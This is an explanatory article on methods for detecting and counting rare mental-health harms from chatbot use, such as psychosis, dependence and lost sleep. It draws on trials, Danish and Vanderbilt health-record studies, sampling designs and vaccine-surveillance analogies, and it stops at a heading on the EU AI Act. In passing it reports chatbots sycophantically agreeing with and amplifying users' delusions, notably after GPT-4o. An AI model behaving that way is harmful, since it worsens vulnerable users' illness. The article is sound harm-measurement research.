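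Neither Kirk nor Luettgau found that dropout rates differed between their randomly assigned groups. This is reassuring, but people in different groups may still have left for different reasons. For example, a warm chatbot might lose people who became too attached, while a cold one might lose people who were bored. The simplest precaution is to ask people who are leaving why they are doing so and whether they have felt worse. A second way to contact participants would also have helped in the Character.AI study, but the researchers collected no identifying information, in line with Prolific's rules.

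### A harmed minority behind a good average

Most of these results are averages, which can hide people who got worse, like the 11% whose depression worsened in the meditation app study. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed 1,284 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. Average sleep quality improved from 4.38 to 5.02 out of 10. Grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance, barely changed, from 2.19 to 2.18 on a four-point scale.

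That is good news about the typical user. But if 13 of the 1,284 participants (1%) had become convinced that they had a special mission, and their scores had risen by two points each, the average would have risen by only 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from chance in this study.

A small average effect is ambiguous in the same way. The extra 0.03 points of loneliness after personal conversations in Fang's trial could mean that everyone became imperceptibly lonelier, or that about 4% of people became lonelier by 0.7 points and nobody else changed.

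Researchers can tell these apart by classifying each participant as better, worse or unchanged. One method is the Reliable Change Index, which the researchers behind *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used to see whose empathy had improved or declined. In its simplest form it is

(score after − score before) ÷ (standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))),

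where reliability is how consistently the questionnaire measures the same person, from 0 to 1. The bottom line is the typical change that measurement error alone would produce. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real change. The standard deviation of loneliness at the start of Fang's trial was 0.77. With a reliability of 0.9, which is an assumption here, someone would have to rise by about 0.67 points to count as lonelier.

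Even then, measurement error would make about 2.5% of people who had not changed count as lonelier, so the count needs a comparison group. Luettgau and colleagues had one, made up of people who talked about hobbies. They counted people who moved into the clinical range on a two-question scale for depression or anxiety, and people whose scores rose by at least two points. Around 6–8% of each group, including the hobby group, got worse by these measures. Without the hobby group, this worsening could easily have been blamed on AI advice.

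The comparison could still have missed a moderate harm. With nine groups of equal size, only about 256 people talked about hobbies. If advice had raised the rate of deterioration from 7% to 10%, the trial would more likely than not have missed the increase.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that 23.0% grew sadder about losing the chatbot while liking it less, which they called a sign of dependency. This figure means little by itself, because a quarter of people would show the same pattern by chance if each rating were equally likely to drift up or down. The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence. The researchers estimated that one extra person would show the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model rather than a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. For warm models and emotional conversations combined, it was one in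 11, or about nine points. This pattern of ratings looks unhealthy, but it falls far short of a diagnosis of addiction.

Studies can also track how each person changes while accounting for dropout. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study of a mental health chatbot, grouped users by how their depression, anxiety, social support and activity changed together. Its model allowed for the possibility that people dropped out for reasons related to how they were doing.

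Symptom scores would still miss some people, since most participants in the mindfulness studies who felt harmed were people whose scores had not worsened. Researchers running a trial of an AI companion could report, for each group, how many people got reliably worse, how many said they had been harmed, and how many were sleeping less or had lost touch with friends. They could check on the same people three months after the trial ended and report how many they could not trace. Other researchers could then combine the counts from several trials, which would be necessary for any harm too rare to appear among 2,000 people.

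## What do health records add?

A large health service holds notes on tens or hundreds of thousands of patients, far more than any of these trials enrolled. Researchers can search those notes without recruiting anyone. They choose a group of patients and a period, search for words such as "chatbot", and have clinicians read every matching note and judge whether each patient's chatbot use seems to have been harmful, helpful or neither.

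### Ten million notes in Denmark

Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched psychiatric service records from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had contact with these services, and staff wrote about 10.7 million notes. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten possible misspellings of each, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT". They got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT.

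The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and judged that 38 patients had potentially come to harm. Eleven of the cases involved delusions, six involved suicidality or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression and anxiety each accounted for fewer than five.

Privacy rules kept Olsen and colleagues from describing individual patients, but the themes they list include using a chatbot to help restrict calories and consulting one compulsively to relieve an obsession. Most accounts sent to The Human Line Project involved delusions, so a checklist based only on those accounts could easily leave out calorie restriction and compulsive reassurance-seeking.

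The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. We can't conclude from these counts that chatbots harm about as many patients as they help, because psychiatrists have much more reason to record harms, such as an encouraged delusion, than practical benefits, such as help with a cover letter.

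### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their own records after more patients began arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in JAMA Psychiatry that October. An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that the team searched for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT" and kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis.

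That left 73 patients. Three raters read their notes and divided them into three groups, which the Russian science magazine N + 1 describes in some detail:

- 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning that using a chatbot had made their symptoms worse.
- 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.
- 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

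| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Conditions counted | Any | Psychosis only |
| Patients judged harmed or possibly harmed | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish rate is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate, mostly because Olsen and colleagues counted every kind of psychiatric harm. Their 11 cases of delusions alone come to 0.020% of patients. They also counted a delusion about a chatbot as potentially harmful, while the Vanderbilt team put patients with no documented chatbot use in a separate group. Including that group would double the Vanderbilt rate to 0.026%.

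Vanderbilt's 0.013% is a share of everyone who received mental health care there, including people with mild anxiety. If, hypothetically, 5% of them had a psychotic illness, the 28 would make up about 0.26% of that 5%. Neither study can give a rate per chatbot user, because neither team knew how many patients used chatbots.

#### Did the chatbots start the illness?

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented use. This difference does not establish that chatbots were making healthy people psychotic.

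The raters' other judgements make that unlikely for most of these patients. They used four categories from a paper by the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors, which Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes. They judged that the chatbot was an amplifier, which made existing symptoms worse, in 18 cases. It was the object of the delusion in six cases and a co-author, which developed a harmful story with the patient, in one. In only three cases was it a catalyst, which set off new symptoms in someone who had been well. Even if all three catalyst cases were first episodes, the raters gave the chatbot another role in at least 14 of the 17.

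People can have symptoms for months before they first see a psychiatrist. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Early psychosis may therefore lead someone to a chatbot, which then makes it worse. That would still be a serious harm, but different from causing the illness.

Age could also explain part of the 61%. The patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and younger patients are more likely to be in a first episode whether or not they use chatbots. With only 28 patients, the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. The study covered a single medical centre and used a rating system that lacked clinical validation.

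Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The researchers point to the model's sycophancy, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and more clinicians had heard of AI psychosis.

### What never reaches the notes

The searches were systematic, but the notes come largely from passive monitoring. A case is counted only if the patient mentions a chatbot or the clinician asks about one, and the clinician then writes it down. The note must also contain one of the 22 Danish search terms, and a note about a patient's "Replika boyfriend" would match none of them.

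Most chatbot use evidently goes unrecorded. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot. In the RAND survey of young Americans described earlier, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 27.7% of those who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had used a chatbot for mental health advice, a share more than a hundred times as large. The survey covered people aged 12 to 21 in late 2025, while the Danish records covered all ages and began before ChatGPT existed, but those differences can hardly explain the whole gap.

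In the same survey, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for such advice had told nobody. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of how patients' chatbot use affects psychiatric care, notes that the survey didn't ask specifically about telling a doctor, and that clinics don't yet routinely ask new patients about AI.

Clinicians may know of problems that searching records for a diagnosis would miss. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey, reported by the medical news service epocrates, 36% of psychologists whose patients used AI had seen patients become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited took part, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to respond. But the Vanderbilt count would not have included dependence without psychosis, however carefully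 a clinician had recorded it.

Nadia, who never saw a psychiatrist, would be missing from both studies.

### When researchers checked records against interviews

Weissman and colleagues (2008) measured how much hospital records miss. They interviewed a random sample of 998 adults recently hospitalized in Massachusetts, and physicians reviewed the interviews and medical records for harm from hospital care. The physicians found at least one adverse event in 23% of patients from the interviews and in 11% from the records.

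The interviews did not simply find everything in the records and more. Agreement between the two methods was poor, with a kappa of 0.20. Together with the two percentages, that implies roughly the following numbers:

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Found by both methods | 54 |
| Found only by interview | 176 |
| Found only in the records | 56 |

Interviews alone would therefore have missed about half the patients whose records showed an adverse event. Some may not have known that anything had gone wrong. Others may have forgotten, since the interviews took place six to 12 months after discharge. People also had to be well enough to take part.

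The records contained 11 serious, preventable events, and interviews added another 21. Nine of those 21 happened after the patient had gone home, where hospital staff could not see them. Harm from a chatbot also usually happens at home, and the clinic has no role in causing it. Psychiatric notes could therefore well miss a larger share, though we can't estimate how much larger from Weissman's figures.

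### A chatbot in the symptom or a chatbot as the cause?

A man who believes that ChatGPT is sending him coded messages may never have used it. People with psychosis often build their delusions from whatever technology is around them, and a generation ago he might have believed the same of his television. If a doctor writes "ChatGPT-related psychosis" in his medical record, the next doctor may assume that ChatGPT was established as the cause.

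Even when a chatbot clearly made things worse, other causes may matter more. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, but not the primary cause. A keyword search would not distinguish this case from one in which the chatbot was the only thing that had changed.

Readers can also mistake a possible harm for a proven one. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* makes a good case for collecting more data from health services, but describes the Danish study as finding 38 cases where chatbot use "caused harm". Olsen and colleagues had written that the notes were compatible with harm but were by no means evidence that chatbots caused it, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without one.

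Comparing patients within the same records doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with psychosis use chatbots, and so do 40 of 100 patients with depression. Clinicians have read about AI psychosis, so they ask patients with psychosis about chatbots more often. As a result, they record chatbot use for half of the users with psychosis but only a tenth of the users with depression. The notes then show 20 users with psychosis and four with depression. The odds of recorded use are six times as high among patients with psychosis, even though both groups use chatbots at the same rate.

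A more useful note would separate the facts from the clinician's opinion about the cause. The facts could include what the patient believes, whether they have used a chatbot, whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first, and what else had changed, such as drugs or sleep.

### Asking every patient

Several researchers want clinicians to ask routinely about chatbots. A March 2026 study of how chatbots respond to psychotic prompts recommended this, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers behind the Danish study, told Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and that staff should discuss chatbot use with them.

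Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, suggest asking patients how they use AI, why they use it, how attached they are to it, whether it has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. They recommend detailed notes, since "uses ChatGPT" gives the next clinician almost no information. Their example note records how many hours a day the patient uses AI, what for, and any effect on relationships, treatment, coping and work. They also warn against blaming AI alone when a patient gives a worrying answer.

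The framework is meant for teaching and individual care, and nobody has validated it yet. Two of its features would cause problems if a health service used it to count harms. First, clinicians are supposed to ask less when AI seems less relevant, so patients whose problems show no obvious link to a chatbot would get fewer questions. Second, one suggested question is "How, if at all, has using AI changed your sleep?" Nadia would answer that it hasn't, so clinicians, like survey designers, should ask about sleep before they mention chatbots.

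To count cases, asking every patient the same few questions would work better than interviewing some of them at length. This need not take much time. One extra minute with each of the 53,974 Danish patients would have added about 900 hours in total, spread over nearly three years and a whole region. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, collected data on chatbot use from consecutive patients at a German outpatient clinic for six months, so an ordinary clinic can do something similar.

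Clinicians would also need to record when a patient doesn't use chatbots. At present, a note that doesn't mention chatbots could mean that the patient doesn't use them or that nobody asked. A form with separate boxes for "not asked", "doesn't use" and "uses" would let researchers count users, at least among patients in care, and use that count as the denominator for rates of harm.

The number of recorded cases would probably jump when clinics began asking. If 100 patients a year had a problem involving a chatbot and clinicians had been recording five, a new routine question that revealed 60 would make the problem look 12 times as common. Researchers would need to know when each clinic started asking to interpret a trend. The same uncertainty already affects the Danish records, where Aarhus University reports a clear rise over time in entries about potentially harmful use.

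### Linking chats to what happened next

Patients can give only a rough date for when their symptoms started, especially if they were psychotic at the time, but a chat log records exactly when each message was sent. Suppose a woman is admitted to hospital in May, and her family thinks she became ill in April, after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot. If her log shows that she was already writing about being followed in February, before the chatbot had agreed with any of it, the chatbot probably didn't cause her illness. It might still have made her illness worse, and the log could show that too.

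Morrin wants to link donated transcripts to health records, in which researchers would look for admissions, compulsory treatment, changes of medication and self-harm. Because both kinds of data are sensitive, they would keep names separate from the transcripts, collect as little as possible and work in secure systems with strict limits on access. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records.

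Morrin hopes that this kind of work will replace anecdotes with "denominators and effect sizes". Reports of suspected cases can't do that alone, because clinicians would submit them only when they already suspected a chatbot. Researchers would also need chat logs from people nobody suspected a chatbot had harmed, including users who stayed well. Some of the most important patients to study would also be the hardest to get consent from. A patient who thinks that a company is reading their thoughts is unlikely to share a year of private conversations, and patients who have died can't consent.

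## How could the methods be combined to find and count a rare harm?

Linking chat logs to health records gives researchers information that neither source provides alone. Researchers could also combine the other methods, using complaints to decide what to ask about, classifiers to decide whom to ask, and interviews to check the answers. Whether they could then count a rare harm depends largely on how many people they reach.

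### How many people would it take?

Suppose researchers question *n* people and find no cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. The upper limit of the 95% interval for the rate is therefore about

3 ÷ *n*.

This rule, called the rule of three, also gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For a harm that affects 0.07% of users, the share in whom OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania, the sample needed is 3 ÷ 0.0007, or about 4,300 people.

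Seeing one case is much easier than measuring the rate. A sample of 4,300 people would contain three cases on average, but finding exactly three is compatible with any rate from about 0.014% to 0.20%. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take about 96 cases, which would require a sample of about 137,000 people.

Even when a study finds no cases, the risk can still be much higher than normal. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months without any liver failure. The rule of three puts the upper limit at one case per 1,000 patients per year. If the background rate is one per 100,000, the data are still consistent with the drug multiplying the risk almost a hundredfold. The rule also assumes that the researchers would have recognised every case. If their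 questions detect only half, the limit doubles from 3 ÷ *n* to 6 ÷ *n*, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a finding of no cases.

Comparing two groups takes more people again. For a standard 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² people.

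In the example at the start, 12% of nightly chatbot users and 10% of non-users slept worse. Telling those rates apart would take about 3,800 people in each group. About 200 per group would be enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, but detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14% would take about 34,000. In a paper on vaccine safety, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) says that detecting a doubling from one in 10,000 would take more than 250,000 per group, which it considers too many for a trial.

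### Interviewing flagged and unflagged users

A two-stage design uses a cheap method to sort everyone, then an expensive one to check a sample from each group. Morgan, McGrath and colleagues (2014), in *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity*, used this design to count Australians receiving public treatment for psychosis. A screening tool identified 7,955 people who probably had a psychotic disorder. The researchers interviewed 1,825 of them and 164 people who had screened negative, so they didn't have to assume the screen had found every case.

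A chatbot company could use its classifier for the first stage. In the earlier example with one million users and 1,000 true cases, the classifier flagged about 5,900 people. Interviewing a random 400 of them would be enough to estimate that about 900 of those flagged were true cases.

The other 100 cases are somewhere among the 994,100 unflagged users. If researchers interview 2,000 of those users, there is an 82% chance that they find no cases at all. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of

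994,100 × 3 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 1,500 missed cases.

After 2,400 interviews, the researchers would have good evidence of about 900 cases but could not rule out another 1,500. If they happened to find one case among the 2,000 unflagged users, they would estimate about 500 missed cases, five times the true number. To bring the upper limit down to 100, they would have to interview about 30,000 unflagged users without finding a case.

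These figures also assume that everyone invited to an interview accepts. In *The Australian Defence Force Mental Health Prevalence and Wellbeing Study*, only 49% of the 3,688 people selected for a second-stage interview took part. If people in trouble are more likely to refuse, the true number of missed cases could exceed the limit. The interviews took place an average of 42 days after the first questionnaire, long enough for some problems to start or clear up. The interviewers didn't know anyone's screening score, so it couldn't influence how hard they looked for a disorder, and that practice is well worth copying.

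### Narrowing the range

A short screening survey would let researchers reach far more unflagged users. Suppose 50,000 of them answer it, including five of the 100 missed cases. If all five report the harm and 1% of the others report it by mistake, researchers would need to interview about 505 people. After confirming the five cases, they would estimate about 100 missed cases, with a range of roughly 30 to 230. This estimate is far more precise than an upper limit of 1,500 and takes about a quarter as many interviews.

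But the interviews would have to be very accurate. If interviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the 500 mistaken answers, 25 false cases would join the five real ones and the estimate would rise to about 600. For severe harms, researchers could ask for a second opinion or, with permission, speak to a relative. They would also need to interview some people who had answered no, because if the survey missed half the real cases, the estimate would be half the true number.

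Another approach is to interview a larger share of the people who seem to be at higher risk. *Epidemiology of Alcohol Use in Late Adolescence in Greece* used data from a school survey that selected every student with a high score on a screening questionnaire for a full interview, but only 30% of those with middle scores and 10% of those with low scores. Researchers correct for this by giving each low scorer more weight, so if they interview one in ten, each counts as ten people.

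Pinterest does something similar every day to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples more heavily from widely seen posts with high risk scores, then reweights the results. The resulting rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would have shown a different pattern. A poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient, but it doesn't bias the estimate, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out.

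When a harm is very rare, oversampling one group weakens what the interviews can show about everyone else. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged users have scores just below the threshold for a flag. An even sample of 2,000 would include about 100 of them, and finding no cases would leave an upper limit of 1,500 cases in that group. Giving the group 1,500 of the interviews would cut its limit to 100. But only 500 interviews would remain for the other 944,000 users, and their limit would rise from about 1,500 to 5,700. Oversampling is a good way to find more cases, but it can't show that the people with low scores are safe, and they may well include users like Nadia, whose chats contain little sign of a problem.

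If unflagged users gave permission, researchers could check their health records for hospital admissions for psychosis, including among people too ill to answer a survey. Many people may agree. National Academies' *Data Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), a review of American vaccine monitoring, describes a registry of about 23,000 people vaccinated around the time of pregnancy, of whom about 85% let researchers review their medical records. They had already volunteered for a safety study, though, and chatbot users may be warier.

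### Estimating the cases that every source missed

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many cases are on neither list. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They marked some animals, released them, and checked how many in the next catch had marks.

Suppose a support group knows of 60 people in a city who had a crisis involving a chatbot. Local clinics know of 40, and 12 people are on both lists. The support group knew about 12 of the clinics' 40 patients, or 30%. If it also knew about 30% of all the cases in the city, there must be 200:

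60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200.

The two lists contain 88 different people, so about 112 are on neither. With small numbers, researchers often prefer Chapman's formula, which corrects a bias in the simpler one:

(60 + 1) × (40 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If the clinics told their patients about the support group, the overlap might be 24 people instead of 12, and the simple formula would give 100 cases, half the true number. If people turned to the support group because they couldn't get an appointment, the overlap might be only 6, and the estimate would be 400.

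Two lists can't show whether either has happened, but a third can help. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three sources of breast cancer cases two at a time and got estimates of 958, 814 and 766 cases. It found that the two sources behind the highest estimate depended on each other. Pooling those two and comparing them with the third gave an estimate of about 803.

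Even when the lists are independent, the formula misses people who would never appear on any of them. Suppose the city also had 800 people like Nadia, who would contact neither a support group nor a clinic about a chatbot. The true total would be 1,000, but the formula would still give 200.

A random sample can replace one of the lists and solve both problems, because everyone has the same chance of selection. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, applied this to 1,029 people treated for breast cancer in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 whose cancer had come back. A review of 200 randomly chosen patients found 31 recurrences, 19 of them not among the 64. The sample contained 188 people who weren't already known cases, so about 10% of such people had an unreported recurrence. Applying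 that rate to all 965 gives about 98, and a total of

64 + 19 × 965 ÷ 188 ≈ 161.5.

The hospitals had therefore reported only about 40% of the recurrences. The 95% interval for the total was 130 to 204, which is reasonably precise for a review of 200 people, but recurrence was common. With 100 missed cases among 994,100 chatbot users, a random sample would have the same problem as the 2,000 interviews. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) adds that almost everyone sampled should take part and that the test should make no errors, although later work relaxes the second condition. Both conditions would be hard to meet in interviews about psychological harm.

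### How vaccine monitoring divides the work

American vaccine monitoring pairs volunteered reports with active surveillance. The National Academies review describes how four systems shared this work for COVID vaccines:

- VAERS collects reports from doctors, manufacturers and the public.
- The Vaccine Safety Datalink searches the records of large healthcare organisations. It covers more than 15.5 million people a year, according to the CDC, the US public health agency.
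- V-safe sent vaccinated people short surveys by text message, daily at first and then weekly.
- The CISA Project has specialists examine unusual or severe cases.

VAERS flagged anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, within a week of the first vaccinations. Each week, the Datalink compared the number of cases of about 23 conditions with the number expected. Checking this often makes false alarms more likely, so the Datalink uses statistical tests designed for repeated checks.

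Even a very large survey can be a poor way to find severe harm. V-safe enrolled more than 10 million people in its first year and quickly identified common reactions such as fatigue and sore arms, but it seems to have detected few of the serious conditions under surveillance. People had to own a smartphone and keep answering, which is hard for someone who is seriously ill, and V-safe had no unvaccinated group for comparison.

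Its free-text box did let people report symptoms that weren't on the list, such as menstrual problems. Software can recognise these from comments such as "missed period".

The two eye medicines mentioned earlier show how finding harms differs from counting them. For the glaucoma drops, Contreras-Salinas and colleagues found about 64 reactions per 10,000 daily doses when they telephoned 246 patients, compared with 0.004 in volunteered reports. The telephone rate was more than 16,000 times as high, although some of the doses sold may never have been used, and the calls covered only Peru. But the volunteered reports described 36 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 from the calls, and included 18 moderate or severe reactions, while the calls found only mild ones. Volunteered reports came from a far larger population, which gave rare reactions more chance to appear.

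Somebody still has to investigate the suspected harms found in reports. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for studies testing 56 suspected drug reactions that researchers had identified from volunteered reports, and found no confirmation of any of them. One later study, on antivirals and birth outcomes, found no link. The other suspected reactions may be real or false alarms, and doctors have no way to tell which.

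Health records aren't enough to settle every question either. Sentinel, the FDA's system for analysing electronic health data, had completed 784 analyses since 2016 by the FDA's count, which contributed to 12 changes to drug labels and one product withdrawal. But a review presented by the Sentinel System (2024) indicates that Sentinel's standard tools were insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, often because the data lacked clinical detail. The data would have a similar gap if psychiatric notes didn't mention chatbots.

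### What carries over to software?

*Near real-time surveillance and tree-based data mining* (2025) describes how researchers monitored two vaccines for older adults. They checked 12 chosen outcomes every two weeks and separately searched for unexpected ones. A chatbot company could check sleep, isolation and signs of delusion in the same way, while reading complaints and free-text answers for unexpected harms.

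A combined system would also need good records of who used what. For COVID vaccines, health authorities recorded the manufacturer and dose number of each shot, along with the recipient's age and sex, so VAERS reports could be compared with an unusually good count of doses given. For a chatbot, the records would need to include the model version, the time spent using it and whether features such as memory were on.

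Reports of problems the product can't plausibly cause help show whether publicity has increased reporting in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center points out that in 2021, reports of sunburn and toothache to VAERS, the US vaccine safety reporting system, rose sharply along with reports of almost everything else. If complaints about a chatbot causing insomnia rise no faster than complaints about unrelated problems, the increase may only mean that more people are complaining.

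Methods that rely on the date of exposure are harder to apply to AI products. A vaccination happens on a particular day, so researchers can compare a person's health in the next six weeks with the same person's health in a later period, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. A company could likewise compare the weeks before and after an update, and might detect a sudden increase in crises. But if it updated its model every four weeks, Nadia would have used six or seven versions while her sleep was getting worse, so no single update would stand out.

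Finding a comparison group may also become harder as more people use chatbots. Vaccine researchers have trouble finding enough unvaccinated people who resemble the vaccinated. Their comparisons sometimes suggest, implausibly, that vaccines halve deaths from all causes within weeks, probably in part because people close to death tend not to get vaccinated. Someone too unwell to use a chatbot could likewise count as a non-user that week and make chatbots look protective.

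Software has a large advantage because a company can release an update to randomly chosen accounts and hold it back from others. Detecting a rate that doubles from 0.07% would require 34,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The company could ask both groups about sleep, friends and changed beliefs, whereas OpenAI's small trial of its sycophantic update mainly showed that users seemed to like it.

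To detect a harm that develops slowly, the company would have to keep the groups separate for months, perhaps by switching memory on for one and off for the other while both received the same updates. The result would show whether memory made things worse, but not whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

### Comparing the five methods

| | Discovery | Counting | Causation | Delay | Cost | Main bias |
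|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint logs | Good for striking harms | Poor | Weak | Days to months | Low | Omit people who don't notice, blame the product or report |
| Classifier flags | Good for harms visible in chats | Poor without interviews | Weak | Hours to days | Low, plus human review | Miss life outside the chat; many flags are false |
| User surveys | Good if they include an open question | Good for common harms | Weak | Weeks | Moderate | Poor memory, careless answers, missing former users |
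| Follow-up studies | Limited by size and questions | Good for common harms | Strong if randomised | Months to years | High | Attrition |
| Health records | Good for severe harms | Treated cases only | Moderate with a fair comparison | Months to years | Moderate | Clinicians don't ask about chatbots |

The ratings apply to each method used alone. For example, random assignment would make surveys or classifier flags much stronger evidence of cause, and interviews with a random sample would make flags far more useful for counting.

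The best combination also depends on the harm. For lost sleep, a survey of several thousand users and similar non-users could measure the difference in sleep, and a randomised trial could then test whether the chatbot caused it. For psychosis, volunteered reports and clinical notes would help researchers write the questions, and a two-stage study could estimate the number of cases. Showing that the chatbot caused them would probably require a very large randomised release or detailed study of individual chat logs.

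### What researchers owe the people they contact

A two-stage study would contact people who never complained, some of them chosen because of what they wrote in private. An invitation that began "our system flagged your conversations" could terrify someone who already believes the company is watching them. It would also be wrong about most recipients, since about 85% of flagged users in the example are not cases.

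Sending the same invitation to flagged and unflagged users avoids singling anyone out. The invitation should still explain that the study uses conversations to decide whom to invite, because people can't give informed consent without knowing that. The company could send the invitations, so that outside researchers learn the names of only those people who agree to take part. Permission for an interview should not count as permission to read chats or medical records, and refusing either request should not affect anyone's account.

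A study could protect records the way the Vaccine Safety Datalink does. Patient data stay behind each healthcare organisation's firewall, approved researchers run their analysis there, and only combined results leave. Someone would also have to match chatbot accounts to hospital records, which is harder, but an independent body could do that and remove the names before anyone analysed the data.

Asking about harm also creates work. Gabe, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic*, randomly assigned 54 lung patients to usual care or to usual care plus a detailed checklist of possible drug reactions. The median number of problems found rose by 20.5 per patient with the checklist and fell by one without it. One nurse said she would not have picked up a patient's depression without the checklist. Nurses used it with 26 patients and made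 32 referrals as a result, and appointments took about 19 minutes instead of nine.

In the two-stage example, about 60 of the 400 flagged people interviewed would be true cases. The researchers would need clinicians on call and would have to know each participant's location to send help. Before the interview, they should explain when they would break confidentiality, such as if someone's life were in immediate danger. Some people will say less after hearing this, but it would be wrong to let them find out halfway through the interview.

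Anonymous surveys may get more honest answers about suicidal thoughts, but nobody can send help to a respondent they can't identify. A reasonable compromise is to immediately show crisis services for the respondent's country and offer a call from a clinician to anyone who leaves a number. If nobody will read the answers over the weekend, the form should make that clear before the question. V-safe had procedures for passing urgent reports to other systems for closer follow-up, and a chatbot survey would need similar procedures from its first day.

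Separately from the study, the company should respond to any message that describes an explicit suicide plan, whether or not the user has joined the study. If the researchers interview 400 of 5,900 flagged users, a flagged user with such a plan has only about a 7% chance of being interviewed.

Helping participants will also affect any later follow-up. If clinicians treat the 60 people they find, fewer may get worse over the next six months, and the study will underestimate how often users get worse when nobody contacts them. Researchers can record who received help and allow for it in their analysis, but they can't ethically withhold help to avoid this bias.

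## Do current rules require anyone to ask?

A two-stage study of chatbot users needs the company's help, because only the company knows who its users are. As of December 2026, none of the main EU or US rules clearly requires the maker of an ordinary chatbot to ask its users about harm. Most of them set out what companies must do once they learn of harm.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must record | Waiting or asking? | Status in December 2026 |
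|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | How the system performs over its lifetime | Active, but not necessarily asking users | Binds nobody before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health and some other events | Waiting | Binds nobody before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers of the most advanced models | Serious incidents and what they did about them | Waiting, though a voluntary code lists surveys | In force since August 2025 |
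| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols | Waiting for signs in chats | In force, with reports due from July 2027 |
| FTC orders | Seven companies | Answers to the FTC's questions | The FTC asks companies, not users | Issued September 2025 |
| FDA device rules | Makers of medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Waiting, unless the FDA orders a study | In force, but only for medical products |

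### The EU's AI Act

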